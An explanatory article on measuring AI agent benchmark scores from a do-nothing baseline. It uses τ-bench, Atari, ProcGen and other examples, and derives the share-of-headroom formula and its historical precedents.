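# Benchmark scores measured from a do-nothing baseline, and what a score below that baseline means

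## Why a raw score needs a baseline

A benchmark for AI agents is a set of tasks with an automatic grader, and its result is usually reported as the percentage of tasks the agent passed. On some well-known benchmarks, an agent that never acts scores above zero, and on one it passes more than a third of the tasks. Measuring from a do-nothing baseline means finding that agent's score and counting other agents' scores from there. Some agents then have negative scores, because they passed fewer tasks than an agent that does nothing.

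The clearest case is τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024 to test customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer and follows an instruction, such as to move a flight to another city and, if the airline refuses, to cancel and rebook. The agent has a written policy (for example, basic economy tickets cannot be modified) and tools to look up, change or cancel database records. The original benchmark has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks.

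### How the grader works

Once the conversation ends, the grader resets the database, replays a reference solution on it, and checks whether the result matches the database the agent left. For some tasks, it also searches the agent's replies for a required string. A task passes only if every check succeeds. The grader does not score the agent's politeness or reasoning.

This procedure is fairly strict. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested it in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* by replaying an old conversation that had passed. It passed again, but failed when they corrupted one database write. A conversation with a wrong answer in place of the required one also failed.

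If a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get the money back, the agent should refuse. The reference solution therefore changes nothing, and the target state of the database is the same as its starting state. An agent that looks up the ticket, reads the policy and declines will reach that state, but so will an agent that stops immediately without reading the customer's message. If the task requires no text, the grader can't distinguish between the two agents and passes both.

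### What an agent that does nothing scores

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) audits ten agent benchmarks. It reports that a do-nothing agent, which returns immediately, scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6.0% on its retail tasks. There are 50 airline tasks, so the agent passes 19 of them.

For comparison, they cite an agent built on GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models in 2024, which scored 35% on the same airline tasks, three points below the idle agent. The leaderboard in Sierra's *tau-bench* repository lists GPT-4o at 42.0% with ordinary tool calling, four points above the idle agent. Either gap amounts to about two tasks or fewer.

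Benchmark designers often report pass@k, the chance that an agent passes a task at least once in k attempts, or pass^k, the chance that it passes in all k. τ-bench uses pass^k to measure reliability. Zhu and colleagues point out that the idle agent scores 38% on both for any k, because it behaves identically every time. A language model varies between attempts, so its pass^k tends to fall as k grows, which makes the idle agent look better by comparison.

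The retail figure is less settled. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues put an empty run through the released grader and found that 5 of the 115 retail tasks passed (4.3%). The earlier 6.0% does not match any whole number of tasks out of 115. Seven tasks would give 6.1%, so my best guess is that someone rounded this to 6% and the decimal was added later.

The two audits' counts still differ by two tasks. Both teams describe the same kind of task, one that needs no database write and no output, so the definition doesn't explain the gap. An edit to the task files between the audits or a counting error could explain it, but neither paper establishes the cause. For practical purposes, the idle agent scores about 5% on retail.

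τ-bench is not the only benchmark with this property. On WebArena, a test of agents that operate websites, Zhu and colleagues put the do-nothing score at 4.4%. Some WebArena tasks have "N/A" as their right answer, and the language model that judges the replies accepts an empty one.

### Has anyone fixed it?

Sierra has revised the tasks, though mostly for other reasons. It reports incorporating a broad set of community fixes to the original airline, retail and telecom tasks. The systems-analysis.ru wiki article *τ-bench* dates the corrected release, version 1.0.0 of the successor benchmark, to March 2026. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that this release substantively changed the grading criteria of 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton University, which runs a public leaderboard of agents, warns on its page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*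 of known faults in 24 of the 50 original tasks, and its main results now use a cleaned subset of the other 26.

Princeton's list of faults includes wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and dates that have already passed. An idle agent passes a refusal task even when the task has none of these faults. Correcting an answer key can even raise the idle agent's score, if the old key wrongly required a change. The 38% therefore applies only to the original airline tasks, and it shouldn't be subtracted from a score on a revised set without running the idle agent again.

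### The terms

The raw score is the number a benchmark's grader gives, before any comparison. A do-nothing agent takes no action that could affect the outcome. It returns at once, submits nothing or leaves the system unchanged. Its score is the floor, which counts as zero. The ceiling, which counts as one, is usually 100% on a pass/fail benchmark, although the score of a reference solution or a strong reference policy can also be used.

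Headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, which is the most an agent can gain by acting rather than doing nothing. An agent's share of headroom is its score minus the floor, divided by the headroom.

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and the do-nothing agent passes four. The floor is 40%, the ceiling is 100%, and the headroom between them is 60 points. An agent that passes seven tasks has a raw score of 70%. It has gained 30 of the 60 available points, so its share of headroom is 50%. An agent that passes three tasks has a raw score of 30%, which is ten points below the floor, so its share of headroom is about −17%.

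Doing nothing scores 38% on the original airline tasks, which leaves 62 points of headroom. Measured from that baseline as a share of the headroom, GPT-4o's 42.0% becomes about 6%, and the 35% that Zhu and colleagues cite becomes about −5%.

### Credit for nothing

An agent with no abilities could have scored most of the 42.0%, but a reader who sees that score will probably think the agent can handle two customers in five.

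The agent may have earned more than four points. Zhu and colleagues describe the flaw as overestimating performance by 38%, but this is better understood as an upper limit. An agent that looked up the ticket, found it non-refundable and declined deserved its pass, while another agent may have got the same pass by giving up. Neither the raw score nor the share of headroom can distinguish these cases. The share of headroom measures only how much better the result was than if nobody had acted, so a competent refusal and an idle one count the same.

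Points an agent would get for doing nothing can also distort comparisons between agents. Normally, if both agents get these points, they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Liu found a case where they did not. Princeton's leaderboard had results for nine models on the airline tasks, each run under two scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. One scaffold was written for this benchmark and the other was general-purpose. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower, which looks like a result of its not being built for the benchmark.

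The gap arose because τ-bench grades an episode only if it formally ends. Under the specialised scaffold, 98% of episodes reached the grader. Only 51% did under the general scaffold, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing episodes under the same rule, the general scaffold's score rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the two scaffolds tied. Most of the gain came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. An agent passes these tasks as long as it leaves the database unchanged.

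Some of the gain came from real work. On tasks that require a change to the database, the general scaffold's score still rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and all 23 newly passing episodes on those tasks contained the required change. But most of the apparent difference in ability came from tasks that pass when the database is left untouched, where one scaffold had received credit and the other often had not.

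### Damage behind a positive number

A raw score can also hide that an agent does worse than doing nothing. In the ten-task benchmark above, four tasks call for no change. An agent that acts too readily might wrongly cancel or rebook in three of those four and complete two of the other six, for a raw score of 30%. Doing nothing would have scored 40%. The agent looks weak but occasionally helpful, although by the benchmark's measure the company would have done better not to use it.

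Something similar must have happened in the τ-bench run at 35%. Even if that agent had solved none of the tasks that need action, it would have reached 38% by passing all the tasks that inaction passes. It therefore failed some of them. Those tasks require no text, so a graded episode can fail there only if the agent changed a database that should have stayed as it was. (An episode that never reached the grader is the other possibility, as Liu's case illustrates.)

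An agent can score above the floor and still behave badly. If the eager agent had completed four of the six remaining tasks, it would have scored 50%, well above the floor, despite making the same three wrongful changes. Comparing a score with the floor reveals damage only when the damage outweighs the good work.

### Are these bad tasks?

Zhu and colleagues count the refusal tasks as a failure of validity. They hold that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, and an agent that does nothing passes these tasks without knowing any ticketing rules. They are right that a single pass on such a task doesn't prove the agent has the ability.

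Still, an agent needs to know when not to act, because customers do ask for refunds that the policy forbids. An agent that grants those refunds fails these tasks, which is useful to know before connecting it to a live booking system. Deleting the tasks would lower the do-nothing baseline, but it would also reward agents that grant every request.

One could instead require some text in the reply. An agent that does nothing would then fail, but one that dumps the entire database into its reply could still pass. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent scores 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks, slightly more than doing nothing, because the grader only checks whether the required string appears somewhere in the reply.

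An easier remedy is to report the baseline score next to the agent's score. Zhu and colleagues' checklist recommends that benchmark developers report the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. They assessed ten benchmarks, including τ-bench, and gave credit for this only to GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants whose developers had reported a search engine's results. If the τ-bench results had listed 38% for an empty program below GPT-4o's 42.0%, readers could have seen how small the difference was.

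## Choosing and measuring the floor

On τ-bench, an agent can do nothing by ending the conversation immediately. On other benchmarks, what counts as doing nothing is less clear, and the choice of definition can change the floor a lot.

### What doing nothing means

A useful rule is to ask what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent, then write a program that produces that outcome.

If the tasks are questions, the program gives an empty answer. Some graders crash on an empty answer, so the program should then submit the emptiest one the format allows. The score can depend heavily on how empty the submission is. In ComtradeBench, an agent downloads trade records from a mock data service, cleans them, and submits a data file with metadata and a log of its run. Zhang and colleagues submitted an empty data file with well-formed metadata and a tidy log, and the benchmark's judge gave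 it 0.648 out of 1. This submission still took some work, since somebody had to write the log, and an agent that submitted no files would presumably score lower. When two versions of an idle agent are plausible, it is best to run both and report both scores.

In a coding task, the do-nothing agent leaves the repository unchanged. If 36 of the grader's 40 tests already pass, the agent scores 90% when the score is the fraction of tests passed, but zero when the task requires all 40 to pass. An unedited document can also score high when the grader measures similarity to an editor's version, because most of the text was probably right to begin with.

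In a game or a control problem, time passes whether or not the agent acts, so the do-nothing agent sends a "no action" command at every time step until the episode ends. Some episodes never end. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced a platform for testing agents on Atari games, which needed an option to cut episodes short because an agent playing Tennis could go forever without serving.

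In a trading or betting task, the do-nothing agent leaves its bankroll untouched. It usually finishes with the money it started with, unless the simulation charges rent or pays interest on cash. Running the agent is therefore safer than assuming its return is zero.

The hardest case is an agent that takes over a system already in operation, such as the heating in an office building. Doing nothing could mean switching the heating off, keeping every valve in its current position, or leaving the old thermostat running. By the rule above, it means leaving the thermostat running, because that is how the building would have been heated without the agent.

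### How to measure it

The first step is to write a do-nothing agent that uses the same interface as every other agent and finishes in the way the benchmark expects. A leaderboard may record a failure when a run never formally ends, as in Liu's τ-bench case, so a do-nothing agent that hangs would produce a misleading floor of zero.

The do-nothing agent should then be run on the same tasks as the agents being tested, with the same grader, random seeds and time limits. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, is a good example, although the baseline is random play rather than inaction. ProcGen is a set of video games that generate new levels from a seed. Keshari drew three seeded samples of levels and ran the trained agents and the random player on the same levels, with 128 episodes per sample and the same rules for counting an episode. Measuring the floor took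 minutes. Using the same seeds matters because Keshari found that the seed used to draw the levels could affect a conclusion.

Each task should also start from a clean state. Zhu and colleagues cite KernelBench, a test of writing GPU code, which left the correct answers in GPU memory where an agent's code could read them. Leftover answers like these could also raise the floor, if a program that computes nothing returns whatever is in memory.

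One run may not be enough to measure the floor, because a simulated customer or a language-model judge may vary between runs even though the idle agent does not. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Leaderboards* that a judge model given the same items repeatedly changed its verdict on 16.2% of them, even with its sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero.

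Record the result for each task as well as the average. Then look at every task that the idle agent passed and find out why. There are a few possibilities:

- The task calls for inaction, like a refund that the airline's policy forbids.
- The grader compared an empty output with an empty target and found a match.
- The environment was already in the goal state, because of a leftover or a mistake in the setup.

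A task that calls for inaction can stay. The others need repair, followed by a new run of the idle agent.

This inspection only finds faults that reward an agent for doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues describe one that it would miss. In CVE-Bench, a test of hacking web applications, agents consistently succeeded at one attack, making the application contact a forbidden outside server. But the agents could contact the server themselves, over a network they shared with it. Success rates fell by 10% when the team closed that route. An idle agent would have failed the task because it would never have contacted the server, so its score would not have revealed the fault.

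A benchmark report should give the floor next to the agents' scores, along with the per-task results, the number of runs, the benchmark version and the idle agent's code. Anyone who later drops faulty tasks can then recompute the floor from the per-task results without running anything.

### The degenerate-agent check

Grynets and colleagues, who work at the software company EPAM Systems, use the do-nothing agent to decide whether a metric deserves to be a headline at all. They call this the degenerate-agent check. Let *f* be the metric, *a*₀ the do-nothing agent and *a*ref a reference agent. The metric is admissible only if

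*f*(*a*₀) + ε ≤ *f*(*a*ref), with ε > 0.

The reference agent must beat the idle one by some margin. If it doesn't, the metric can't be a headline figure, and no automated loop that tunes prompts or learns from experience may optimise it.

They adopted the rule after an empty migration outscored one of their agents on every headline metric they had published by then. The agent translates database code from Oracle's dialect of SQL into PostgreSQL's. They trace the empty migration's higher scores to two metrics.

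One metric was whether PostgreSQL accepted the translated code. PostgreSQL accepts a function body without checking that the things it refers to exist, so wrapping a statement in a function makes it easy to get accepted. About 78% of the "ok" verdicts proved nothing for this reason. When the team counted only the verdicts where PostgreSQL had resolved the references, a headline difference of 6.15 percentage points shrank to 0.45 and was no longer statistically significant.

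The other metric was behavioural fidelity, meaning how closely the output of the translated code matched what Oracle printed. Two empty outputs had a similarity of 1.0. Oracle printed nothing on 11 of the first 20 pieces of code the team had selected, and an empty migration prints nothing either, so it scored 1.0 on all 11. Its average over the 20 was therefore at least 0.55, assuming that similarity can't be negative. The real agent had no non-trivial exact matches with Oracle on the 20 until the fifth fix to its prompt.

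The check takes little effort and is clearly worth running, but its result depends on the reference agent. If the reference agent scores below the idle one, the metric may be defective, or the agent may really be worse than doing nothing. On τ-bench's airline tasks, with the same grader, the GPT-4o run that scored 35% would fail the check against the idle agent's 38%, while the one that scored 42.0% would pass if ε is no more than four points.

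It is better to keep a real agent as the reference than to use a known correct solution, and to treat a failed check as a reason to inspect the tasks, not as proof that the metric is bad. Using a known correct solution would prevent a weak agent from counting against the metric, but it would make the check too lenient. A perfect migration would have scored 1.0 on behavioural fidelity, well above the empty one, so the metric would have passed.

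The inequality also doesn't specify the size of ε. Grynets and colleagues' rule for comparing two versions of an agent would work here. They run each version at least five times and report "no result" unless the difference in scores exceeds the sum of the two score ranges plus a set margin. An idle agent whose score never varies has a range of zero, so ε would be the reference agent's range plus the margin.

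A metric can pass the check and still be poor. ComtradeBench's judge scores an empty data file well below the leading agents, but Zhang and colleagues found that it gave invented records 0.987, the same score it gave the correct ones.

The empty migration is a good test of the metric, but its higher score is only limited evidence about the agent. A company that decides against using a migration agent still has its working Oracle database, not an empty PostgreSQL one, so the empty migration's score doesn't represent what the company would have had without the agent.

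### Random play as the floor

Research on game-playing agents more often sets zero at the score of a player that picks its actions at random. The early Atari results show that random play and inaction can score very differently, even though neither requires skill.

Bellemare and colleagues ran 37 baseline agents on each game. One picked a random action on every frame. Another 18 each repeated a single action for the whole game, one for each of the 18 actions an Atari joystick allows, including no action. The other 18 did the same but acted at random 5% of the time. The table gives the scores of the best agent of each type on five games, along with those of the best of five learning agents and a human beginner.

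| Game | Random | Best constant action | Best constant action, 5% random | Best learning agent | Human beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 288 | 650 | 338 | 987 | 620 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 160 | 451 | 665 | 156 |
| Boxing | −1 | −25 | −10 | 44 | −2 |
| H.E.R.O. | 712 | 0 | 148 | 6459 | 6087 |
| Zaxxon | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3365 | 820 |

In Boxing, no constant action scored above −25. Doing nothing is a constant action, so it scored −25 or worse, while random play nearly drew. One learning agent scored −3, which is below the floor if the floor is random play, but at least 22 points above it if the floor is inaction.

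In Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, the no-action policy scored highest, ahead of the learning agents, because it didn't play and so never lost a point. An agent in Tennis could beat random play and still lose points that an idle player would have kept.

A random agent can also score so badly that every other agent looks good by comparison. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) tested groups of agents in more than 50 simulated social situations. They rescaled the scores so that the worst agent had zero and the best had one, and they included a random agent as a rough lower bound. In a game called Coins, players usually score around zero if they don't cooperate and earn large positive scores if they do. The random agent got a large negative score, so after rescaling, all the trained agents seemed to do well, although none of them had learned to cooperate.

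Suppose a random agent scores −100, full cooperation scores 20, and a trained agent that never cooperates scores 0. With random play as the floor, the trained agent has covered 100 of the 120 points between the floor and full cooperation, or 83%. If an idle agent also scores 0 and we use that score as the floor, the trained agent has covered 0%.

In one Collaborative Cooking scenario from the same benchmark, random play beat every trained agent. The agent being tested joins players who already know how to run the kitchen. Agapiou and colleagues report that the trained agents got in these players' way and the random agent mostly didn't. Because the random agent happened to behave like an absent one, the result is close to evidence that the kitchen was better off without the trained agents. An agent that stood still might have scored even higher, or it might have scored lower by blocking a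 doorway.

The random floor also depends on how the designer wrote the list of actions. ProcGen games offer 15 actions, but Keshari counts only 4 to 11 with distinct effects, depending on the game. In miner, three of the actions move left and three move right, so a random player is three times as likely to pick "left" as an action that appears only once. Removing the duplicates could change the random floor, even though the game and the do-nothing floor would stay the same.

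### An agent that can't see, and an agent that can't vary

The ProcGen paper gives a minimum score for each game so that others can rescale their results. These scores came from training an agent with its observations masked, not from random play. The agent learned from its rewards but never saw the screen.

Keshari found that random play scored below this minimum in most games. In coinrun, random play scored −0.34 on the published scale, about a third of the whole range below zero. Unlike a random agent, a blind agent can presumably still learn which buttons tend to earn reward. Reading the published zero as "chance level" therefore sets the bar too high in most of these games.

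The masked agent is still a good baseline for testing whether an agent uses what it observes, because an agent that can't beat it hasn't shown that it does.

The best constant action, repeated throughout the game, is a cruder baseline of the same kind. In Asterix, repeating a single action scored 650, slightly more than the human beginner. An agent that scores 600 has more than doubled the random score, but reaching that score requires no more than holding the joystick in one position.

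Bellemare and colleagues used all 37 baselines together, setting the worst baseline score in each game to zero and the best to one. A score above one means that the agent beat every trivial policy they tried, as the learning agents did in 40 of 55 games. A score of zero is less informative, because it means only that the agent matched the worst baseline. In Tennis, doing nothing was the best baseline, so an idle agent scores one.

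Constant policies are also useful outside games. Zhang and colleagues recommend running a few fixed rules before an experiment, such as always retrying after a fault and always skipping the faulty page. If these rules get the same score, the choice between them doesn't affect the result, so the experiment can't show who chooses well.

### A simple competent rule

A script that does the job in an obvious way is a much harder baseline to beat. Zhang and colleagues report that a rule-based script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100 on ComtradeBench, while two frontier models, Kimi and Claude, each averaged 97.5. The models had little chance to do better because the benchmark's scaffold made the important decisions, such as when to retry and which duplicates to remove.

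Anyone deciding whether to pay for a language model should want this comparison, and 0.7 points is a small improvement to pay for. But the comparison is a poor measure of harm. An agent that scored 90 would be below the script, yet it could still have retrieved most of the data, which is far better than having none.

### Taking the better of random play and inaction

Random play sometimes scores higher than doing nothing and sometimes lower, so one can run both and set zero at the higher score on each problem. The probabilistic planning competitions, in which programs choose actions under uncertainty, are generally understood to have used this rule. They also turned negative results into zeros, which is a separate decision. *Vejde* (Nyberg and Johnson, 2025) follows the 2014 competition's scoring method, with random and do-nothing policies as the lower bound. It uses ten problems from each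 of eight domains, including lift control and road traffic, and every problem lets the agent do nothing at each of its 40 steps.

An agent that scores above zero under this rule has beaten both trivial policies, a sensible minimum for claiming any skill. A negative score is harder to interpret. In Boxing, the rule would set zero at random play's score of −1, so the learning agent's −3 would come out negative even though the agent is far better than an idle player. Publishing both baseline scores would fix this, and it takes no extra work once somebody has run them.

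A score close to the floor also needs careful interpretation. Prost, the planner that won the 2014 competition's probabilistic track, did little better than doing nothing on some academic advising problems. Nyberg and Johnson were unsure whether Prost was badly suited to these problems or doing nothing was the best policy. One of their own trained agents averaged 0.77 in that domain, compared with Prost's 0.41, so they doubt that doing nothing was best.

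### Which floor for which claim

Each of these baselines answers a different question:

| Floor | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Do-nothing agent | Did the agent leave things better than if nobody had used it? |
| Random actions | Did it choose its actions better than chance? |
| Best constant action | Did it gain anything by varying its actions? |
| Agent trained without observations | Did it make use of what it observed? |
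| Simple competent rule | Is it worth having instead of a cheap script? |
| Better of random play and inaction | Did it beat both trivial policies? |

Calling an agent "worse than not using the agent" compares its results with what would happen without it. Of these floors, only the do-nothing agent's score estimates that. People who switch off a booking agent don't replace it with a program that presses buttons at random, so they can't use a score below random play to decide whether to switch it off.

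Keshari's results for miner show that reading a below-random score that way would be misleading. The trained agents assign a probability to each action. When they drew their actions from those probabilities, they averaged 5.93, about five times the random player's 1.17. When they always took the most probable action, the same agents averaged 0.60, which is below chance. This is possibly because such an agent can repeat a failing sequence that a random player would eventually break out of, though Keshari does not isolate the cause. Only a run with an idle miner would show whether 0.60 is better or worse than standing still.

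A do-nothing baseline shows whether using an agent is better than not using it only if nobody would do the work without the agent. If a human clerk would otherwise handle the refunds, an agent that scores above an empty program may still be a poor replacement for the clerk.

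## Computing the share of headroom

A score's share of headroom is the raw score minus the measured floor, divided by the distance from the floor to the ceiling. The result depends on the scale of the raw scores and on what counts as the ceiling.

### The formula

We write *S* for the raw score, *F* for the floor, *C* for the ceiling and *h* for the share of headroom. We want *h* to be 0 when the score equals the floor and 1 when it equals the ceiling. Many curves would do this, but the usual choice is a straight line, because then each extra raw point adds the same amount to *h*.

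A straight line has the form *h* = *aS* + *b*. The two requirements give *aF* + *b* = 0 and *aC* + *b* = 1. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *a*(*C* − *F*) = 1, so *a* = 1/(*C* − *F*). The first equation then gives *b* = −*F*/(*C* − *F*). Putting these back into the line:

*h* = (*S* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*)

If an agent passes 50% of τ-bench's original airline tasks, where the do-nothing floor is 38%, its share of headroom is (0.50 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38) = 0.12/0.62, or about 19%. This is the fraction of the possible gain over doing nothing that the agent achieved.

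With costs and errors, lower is better, and the formula becomes:

*h* = (*F* − *S*) / (*F* − *C*)

Suppose heating an office building costs $200 a day with its old thermostat, the do-nothing baseline, and $150 with an engineer's best controller. An agent that spends $160 saves $40 of a possible $50, so its share is 80%. An agent that spends $210 has a share of −20%. If the ceiling is a cost or error of zero, the formula simplifies to 1 − *S*/*F*.

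The cost version is the original formula with the numerator and denominator both multiplied by −1, so a program needs only one of them, as long as it never flips the sign of just one part.

### Units and scales

Switching from dollars to euros, or from percentages to numbers of tasks, leaves *h* unchanged. If every score *S* becomes *kS* + *m*, the *m* cancels in both subtractions and the *k* cancels in the division. On τ-bench, an agent with a raw score of 50% passes 25 of the 50 tasks, and the idle agent passes 19. Counting in tasks gives (25 − 19)/(50 − 19) = 6/31, or 19%, the same as with percentages.

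A raw score of zero therefore has no special meaning. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) uses this formula to rescale the scores of simulated robots, with random play as the floor and a published "optimal" score as the ceiling. In a humanoid task called reach, random play scores −5,024 and the optimal score is 12,000. A robot that scored 0 would have covered 5,024 of the 17,024 points between them, or about 30%, but someone who saw only the raw score would probably conclude that it had learned nothing.

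A nonlinear conversion does change *h*. Suppose a program initially takes 10 seconds, the fastest known version takes 1 second, and an agent gets it down to 2 seconds. Measured in seconds, the agent has saved 8 of a possible 9, or 89%. Measured in runs per second, it has gone from 0.1 to 0.5 when the ceiling is 1, which is 44%. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of speed counts the same, it gets 70%, and all three calculations are correct.

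A benchmark's designers should therefore choose the scale before they see any results, and choose one on which a difference of a given size matters the same amount anywhere on the scale. For example, seconds are a sensible scale if a company pays for computing by the second.

The alternative is a nonlinear scale, which *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) uses for several tasks about making software faster. If *p* is an agent's progress from the starting program towards an estimated limit, the reward is ln(1/(1 − *p*))/ln 20. Getting 50% of the way to the limit earns 0.23, 75% earns 0.46, and 95% earns 1. Each halving of the remaining gap adds the same amount to the reward, which is reasonable if each one is about as hard as the last. But a reader who takes 0.23 to mean 23% of the way will underestimate the agent's progress by more than half.

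### Comparing agents on one task and on several

On a single task, changing the floor or the ceiling can't change which agent comes first, as long as the ceiling is above the floor. The difference between two agents' shares is the difference between their raw scores divided by the headroom:

*h*<sub>A</sub> − *h*<sub>B</sub> = (*S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>B</sub>) / (*C* − *F*)

Dividing by a positive number keeps the sign, so the agent with the higher raw score always has the higher share.

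The floor affects claims such as "twice as good". Agents with raw scores of 44% and 50% look similar, but over a floor of 38% they have gained 6 and 12 points, so the second agent's share of headroom is twice the first's. The ceiling doesn't affect this ratio, because both gains are divided by the same headroom.

Averaging over several tasks is different, because the order of the agents can change. In this example, doing nothing scores 0 on the first task and 80 on the second, and the ceiling is 100 on both:

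| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, raw score | 60 | 85 | 72.5 |
| Agent B, raw score | 45 | 92 | 68.5 |
| Agent A, share of headroom | 60% | 25% | 42.5% |
| Agent B, share of headroom | 45% | 60% | 52.5% |

Agent A leads on raw scores, but Agent B leads on shares of headroom. One raw point is 1% of the headroom on the first task and 5% on the second, so converting to shares makes a point on the second task count five times as much as a point on the first.

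This is often desirable. If the second task is to edit a document that was already mostly right, an agent can add at most 20 points, and a raw average gives those points too little weight. But whoever chooses the floors and ceilings also chooses how much each task counts, and can change a leaderboard without changing any raw scores.

### What the share contains when tasks are pass/fail

On a pass/fail benchmark, we can split the share of headroom into two parts that mean different things. Let *f* be the fraction of tasks that the do-nothing agent passes. These are the free tasks. Let *p*₀ be the tested agent's success rate on the free tasks and *p*₁ its success rate on the rest. Its raw score is then

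*S* = *f p*₀ + (1 − *f*) *p*₁

The floor is *f* and the ceiling is 1. Putting these into the formula gives

*h* = (*f p*₀ + (1 − *f*) *p*₁ − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

which simplifies to

*h* = *p*₁ − *f*(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *f*)

The share of headroom is the agent's success rate on tasks that need action, minus a penalty for the tasks it failed that would have passed if it had done nothing.

On τ-bench's airline tasks, *f* = 0.38. An agent with *p*₀ = 0.70 and *p*₁ = 0.30 would have a raw score of 0.38 × 0.70 + 0.62 × 0.30 = 0.452. The penalty would be 0.38 × (1 − 0.70)/0.62, or about 0.18, so its share of headroom would be 0.30 − 0.18, or about 0.12. On average over many runs, it would complete 9.3 of the 31 tasks that need action and fail 5.7 of the 19 that doing nothing would pass. The net gain would be 3.6 tasks out of a possible 31.

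A second agent that never spoils a free task but completes only 11.6% of the others would also have a raw score of 0.452 and a share of about 0.12. A company would want to treat these two agents very differently, because the first can do nearly a third of the real work, far more than the second, and might become useful if something stopped it from making changes it shouldn't.

So *p*₀ and *p*₁ should both appear next to the share of headroom, because the overall score doesn't determine them. An agent that passes 21 of the 50 airline tasks, which is GPT-4o's 42.0%, might have kept all 19 free passes and completed 2 of the other 31 tasks, or spoiled every free task and completed 21 of the 31, or done anything in between.

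The two rates are the tested agent's success rates on the tasks the idle agent passed and on the tasks it failed. Computing them takes no extra runs if the benchmark has published results for each task. If the idle agent's result on a task varies between runs, sorting the tasks by whether the reference solution changes anything gives a cleaner split.

Like the raw score, *p*₀ still can't separate a correct refusal from giving up.

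Here, *h* is calculated for the whole benchmark, not for each task, because a free task has a floor and a ceiling of 1. Its headroom is therefore zero, and the formula would divide by zero.

### Older uses of the formula

The formula is at least a century old, and people in several fields arrived at versions of it. In 1925 the entomologist W. S. Abbott published a correction for insecticide trials. Some insects would have died anyway, so he compared the treated insects with an untreated group. If 20% of the untreated insects die and 60% of the treated ones do, the corrected figure is (60 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 50%, which means the insecticide killed half of the insects that would otherwise have lived.

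The untreated group is a do-nothing baseline. Abbott's correction is simpler to interpret than the share of headroom, because insecticide can't revive an insect that would have died anyway. In the notation above, *p*₀ is always 1, so there is no penalty term and *h* equals *p*₁. An agent can turn a pass into a failure, so its share of headroom combines *p*₁ with the penalty term.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much two raters agree when sorting items into categories. Its baseline is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters agree on 70% of items and chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

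Measuring scores from a do-nothing floor doesn't change how agents rank on a single task, because the floor is the same for every agent. Kappa can change the ranking of rater pairs, because its floor depends on how often each rater uses each category. Two pairs can agree equally often and have different kappas.

Weather forecasters use the version of the formula for errors, where lower is better. The floor *F* is the error of a simple reference forecast, such as the long-run average for that time of year, and the ceiling is an error of zero, so a forecast with error *S* has a skill score of 1 − *S*/*F*. A forecast with a quarter of the reference's squared error has a skill score of 0.75. The meteorologist Allan Murphy analysed skill scores of this kind in 1988.

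Researchers working on game-playing agents adopted the formula with a human's score as the ceiling. For each game, *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2015) set 0% at the score from random play and 100% at a human tester's score. Cole and colleagues cite this human-normalized score as a precedent for theirs.

### Choosing the ceiling

OWE-Bench shows how much ceilings can differ. It has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, and an agent gets between 4 and 18 hours for each. Most tasks start from a working solution that the agent has to improve. In the aircraft task, the unchanged starting design earns a reward of 0.227, so a design with a reward of 0.60 has covered (0.60 − 0.227)/(1 − 0.227), or 48% of the headroom.

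(The paper's terms differ from the ones used here. Cole and colleagues call the starting point the "baseline", and they use "floor" for the score of a missing or invalid submission. Their baseline is also not always inaction: in one design task it is the score for copying a public example.)

The simplest ceiling is a theoretical maximum. Six OWE-Bench tasks have an exact maximum, such as solving every chess puzzle in a test set. This ceiling never moves and needs no judgement, but an agent may be unable to reach it, for instance because some tasks are faulty. If wrong answer keys made, say, five of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks impossible to pass, the real ceiling would be 90%, and a raw score of 50% would be 0.12/0.52, or 23% of the headroom, instead of 19%.

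Another six tasks have ceilings that are engineering estimates of the best possible result, such as the fastest a chip could run a calculation.

An expert's solution is a more realistic ceiling, since at least one person has reached it. *IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 data-analysis notebooks published on Kaggle, a site for data scientists. The agent works through the same analysis with a simulated user, and succeeds if its predictions match or beat the original notebook's. The three best agents succeeded on 40% of the tasks.

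Using the expert's result as a pass mark discards information, though, because an agent that falls just short of the notebook fails just like one that predicts the same value for every case. DeepSeek-R1 nearly did the latter on one task, where it submitted a median from the training data and kept to that approach. Scoring attempts on a scale with a constant prediction as the floor and the notebook as the ceiling would show how far each failed attempt got.

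Experts may also know things the agent doesn't. Li and colleagues therefore give the simulated user a summary of the decisions behind the notebook, which it can pass on to the agent during the conversation. The comparison is then fairly even, as long as the user does so.

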